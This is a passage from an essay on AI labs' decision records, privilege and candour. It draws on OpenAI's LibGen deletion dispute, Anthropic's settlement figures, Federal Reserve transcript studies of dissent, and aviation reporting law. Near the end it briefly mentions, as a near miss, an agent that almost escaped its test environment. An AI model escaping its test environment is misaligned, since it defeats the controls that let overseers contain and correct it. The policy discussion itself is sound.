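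The dispute over OpenAI's messages was about privilege. Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) sets out the history. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen, and the company turned them into two datasets for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both in mid-2022. After authors sued, OpenAI's lawyers wrote in March 2024 that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". The company later said that lawyers had been involved in the decision, withdrew the letter and replaced it with a version without the explanation. By July 2025 it was saying that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

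In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the messages, which she considered "likely probative of willfulness" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)). Stein, who reviewed her order, told OpenAI in January that its changes of position were "not a good look" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026)). But in February he set the order aside. Mentioning "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up its privilege. OpenAI had also promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was lawful, an argument that would have required it to let the authors see the advice behind that belief.

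The authors received the copies of the datasets that OpenAI could recover, but not the lawyers' messages. They say the copies are incomplete. Stein's ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed their copyrights.

This ruling suggests that a lab can keep decision records that state its business reasons without exposing its lawyers' advice, as long as it keeps the two apart. OpenAI's witness also named people involved in the deletion and said when they made the decision, details that a decision record would include. OpenAI got into trouble because it explained the deletion almost two years afterwards and then changed the explanation. A record written in mid-2022 could have given non-use as the reason, if that was true, and noted that OpenAI had taken legal advice.

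### Did the records cause the harm, or the conduct?

One way to separate the two is to ask what would have happened if nobody had written anything down. Anthropic would still have had millions of pirated files, and Alsup's ruling against it depended on those files. Messages about its motives mattered mainly to the damages. US copyright law normally allows between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 books in the settlement, that gives:

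| | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $360 million |
| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.4 billion |
| Maximum if wilful | $150,000 | $72 billion |

The authors could have won as much as they got without proving that anyone at Anthropic knew it was breaking the law. The messages may still have made Anthropic keener to settle, because they increased the risk of a far larger award. But even that risk came mostly from the conduct itself. The law deliberately punishes knowing infringement more heavily, and a company has little reason to complain if an accurate message shows what it knew.

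A record itself does harm when it misleads a court. A lawyer may present a joke as a confession, or a junior employee's guess as the company's considered view. Casual messages are especially easy to misuse this way, and a lab will have thousands of them whether or not it keeps a decision log. The remark about the company laptop was one engineer's reaction. A proper record would have included both the objection and Meta's answer, if Meta had one.

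Publishing a record adds a further risk for the lab, because it could give people enough evidence to sue. Normally they have to start a lawsuit before they can demand a company's documents, and a judge may dismiss a weak claim before they get that far. The published evidence would, however, benefit anyone the lab has injured.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its debates

The claim about candour is easier to test in central banking. From the 1970s, staff at the US Federal Reserve taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards, and most learned only in October 1993 that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later did the same for new ones. Its chairman, Alan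 Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The discovery surprised most members, so researchers can compare what the same people said before and after they expected publication. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, analysed 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, recording when members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals aloud as well as in formal votes. They found that members voiced less dissent after 1993. Their working paper of the same title (2004) reports that dissent fell on both the interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

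Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used the same data to count dissents by voting members in two periods of 32 meetings:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissents voiced by governors, based in Washington | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Dissents voiced by presidents of regional banks | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes, both groups | 35 | 13 | −63% |

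Swank and colleagues found that interest rate decisions were, if anything, more complicated in the later period, so a simpler economy doesn't seem to explain the fall in dissent. They suspect that the arguments moved to private conversations before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, described the Board's gathering the day before as a much truer exchange of ideas. The regional presidents did not attend that gathering, which would help explain why dissent fell most among the governors. But Meyer joined after the change, so his account can't show that publication caused these conversations.

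Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as costs. They used software to count words, questions and numbers in the transcripts and to identify which topics each member discussed. They also separated each meeting's review of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the more spontaneous debate about what to do.

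After 1993, debate at the Fed became more scripted. The average member spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Some of this could have other causes. For example, the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. A newcomer has more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect newcomers more, while a recession or a change in editing should affect everyone. Their model was:

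y = member + meeting + η × experience + φ × (experience × after 1993)

Here y is a measure such as how many numbers a member used. The first two terms account for each person's usual habits and for anything unusual about each meeting, and η is the normal effect of another year at the Fed. The value φ is the change in the effect of experience once members expected publication. For numbers used in the economic review, φ was −0.21. A member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague therefore increased their use of numbers by 4.2 more, about half the earlier average of 8.3.

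Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in the economic review, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy debate, however, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less of the language that usually went with dissent. The result on dissent is less secure, because it lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40, and when they used Meade's hand-coded dissents.

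Hansen and colleagues weighed the gain in preparation against the loss from conformity by measuring how well each member's topics predicted what other members discussed later. Newcomers became more influential, including with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain was at least as large as the loss, but they do not conclude that interest rate decisions improved.

A more recent study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), tries to answer that question using 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008. Disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among presidents. But the study estimates that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their personal leanings. This estimate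 depends heavily on the study's model of what members knew and wanted, but it suggests that a drop in dissent doesn't always mean useful insight was lost.

### Would staff at an AI lab react the same way?

The Fed studies are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect on a lab than to its size. Safety reviewers who expect outsiders to read their assessment have a reason to check test results more carefully, but a junior reviewer may hesitate more to contradict the head of research. As at the Fed, some of the argument could move to unrecorded conversations.

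The risk to candour is greater at a lab than at the Fed. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, whereas a lab can usually dismiss an employee at short notice, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 will have reminded staff of that. It was also unlikely that anyone would sue over an interest rate and quote committee members' doubts in court. The studies therefore measure concern about reputation but not fear of litigation.

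The Fed, however, published almost every word with the speaker's name attached. A decision record is a summary of perhaps two pages, written after people have had time to think, and it needn't name those who objected. It should therefore discourage people from voicing half-formed ideas much less than a transcript would.

### Ways to protect candid advice

The Bank of England tries to keep the benefits of publication while avoiding the drawbacks. Hansen and colleagues explain that its rate-setters debated freely one day and read out prepared statements the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. A lab could similarly let people argue freely about a release, then ask each reviewer for a short written position. It would publish the reasons, the main objection and the reply, without attributing remarks to individuals.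 The real decision could end up being made in the private discussion, as Swank and colleagues fear, so the record should include any argument that changed the outcome.

Publishing records after a fixed delay helps less than it might seem. Fed members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. Delay also doesn't protect a lab in a lawsuit, because discovery covers unpublished documents.

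Letting staff dissent anonymously would address their fear of managers more directly. But in a group of five reviewers, colleagues can often guess who objected. Someone outside the chain of command could collect the objections and publish only their number and subjects. Anonymity also makes it hard to ask critics what evidence would change their minds. If the lab knows who the critics are, a court can probably force the lab to name them.

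Only a change in the law would deal with lawsuits, and aviation offers a model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others in American aviation, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People suing for damages over a crash can't use the official investigators' conclusions about its cause, though they can use the facts the investigators gathered.

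A similar law for AI could bar plaintiffs from using a reviewer's written opinion in a suit for damages, but still let them obtain the test results, the release date and the name of the person who approved the release. The researcher who worried about ransomware could then write frankly, and the hospital could still show that the lab's tests were inadequate.

But such a law could shield wrongdoing. A company might label every awkward document a safety opinion, and the hospital would lose its best proof that managers had ignored a warning. If the protection had covered choices about training data, it might have hidden the messages about LibGen. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by excluding crimes, deliberate violations and documents that exist for other purposes, and by giving regulators full access. A judge could also read disputed documents privately, as Wang did with a sample of OpenAI's.

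These limits would only partly answer the objection, because whether managers knew about a danger is often the central question in a lawsuit. Aviation's reporting system mostly covers accidental errors that might otherwise go undiscovered, whereas a company releases weights deliberately. The case for legal protection is therefore stronger for reports of near misses, such as an agent that almost escaped its test environment, than for records of release decisions.

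### The risk of having no records

Even if a lab decides that it is safest to write down as little as possible, some laws already require developers to keep certain documents. In the United States, anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable. OpenAI avoided such a finding because Wang decided that legal uncertainty at the time of the deletion was not enough to support one.

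Withholding records also makes it harder for a lab to defend itself. To help keep its lawyers' messages private, OpenAI gave up the argument that it had believed its conduct was lawful. It can still argue fair use and dispute the authors' evidence of wilfulness. But defendants in copyright cases can sometimes reduce the damages to $200 per infringement by proving good faith, and OpenAI can no longer try to do so.

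A lab sued over a dangerous release would want to show that it had looked for the danger and responded sensibly to what it found. Staff may not remember the details years later, and a jury may distrust an explanation produced only after the lawsuit began. In the ransomware example, the lab would have to explain the alarming sentence even if the warning survived only in a chat message. A record of the warning, the two weeks of extra tests and the reasons for going ahead would give the lab much more evidence that someone had acted on the warning.
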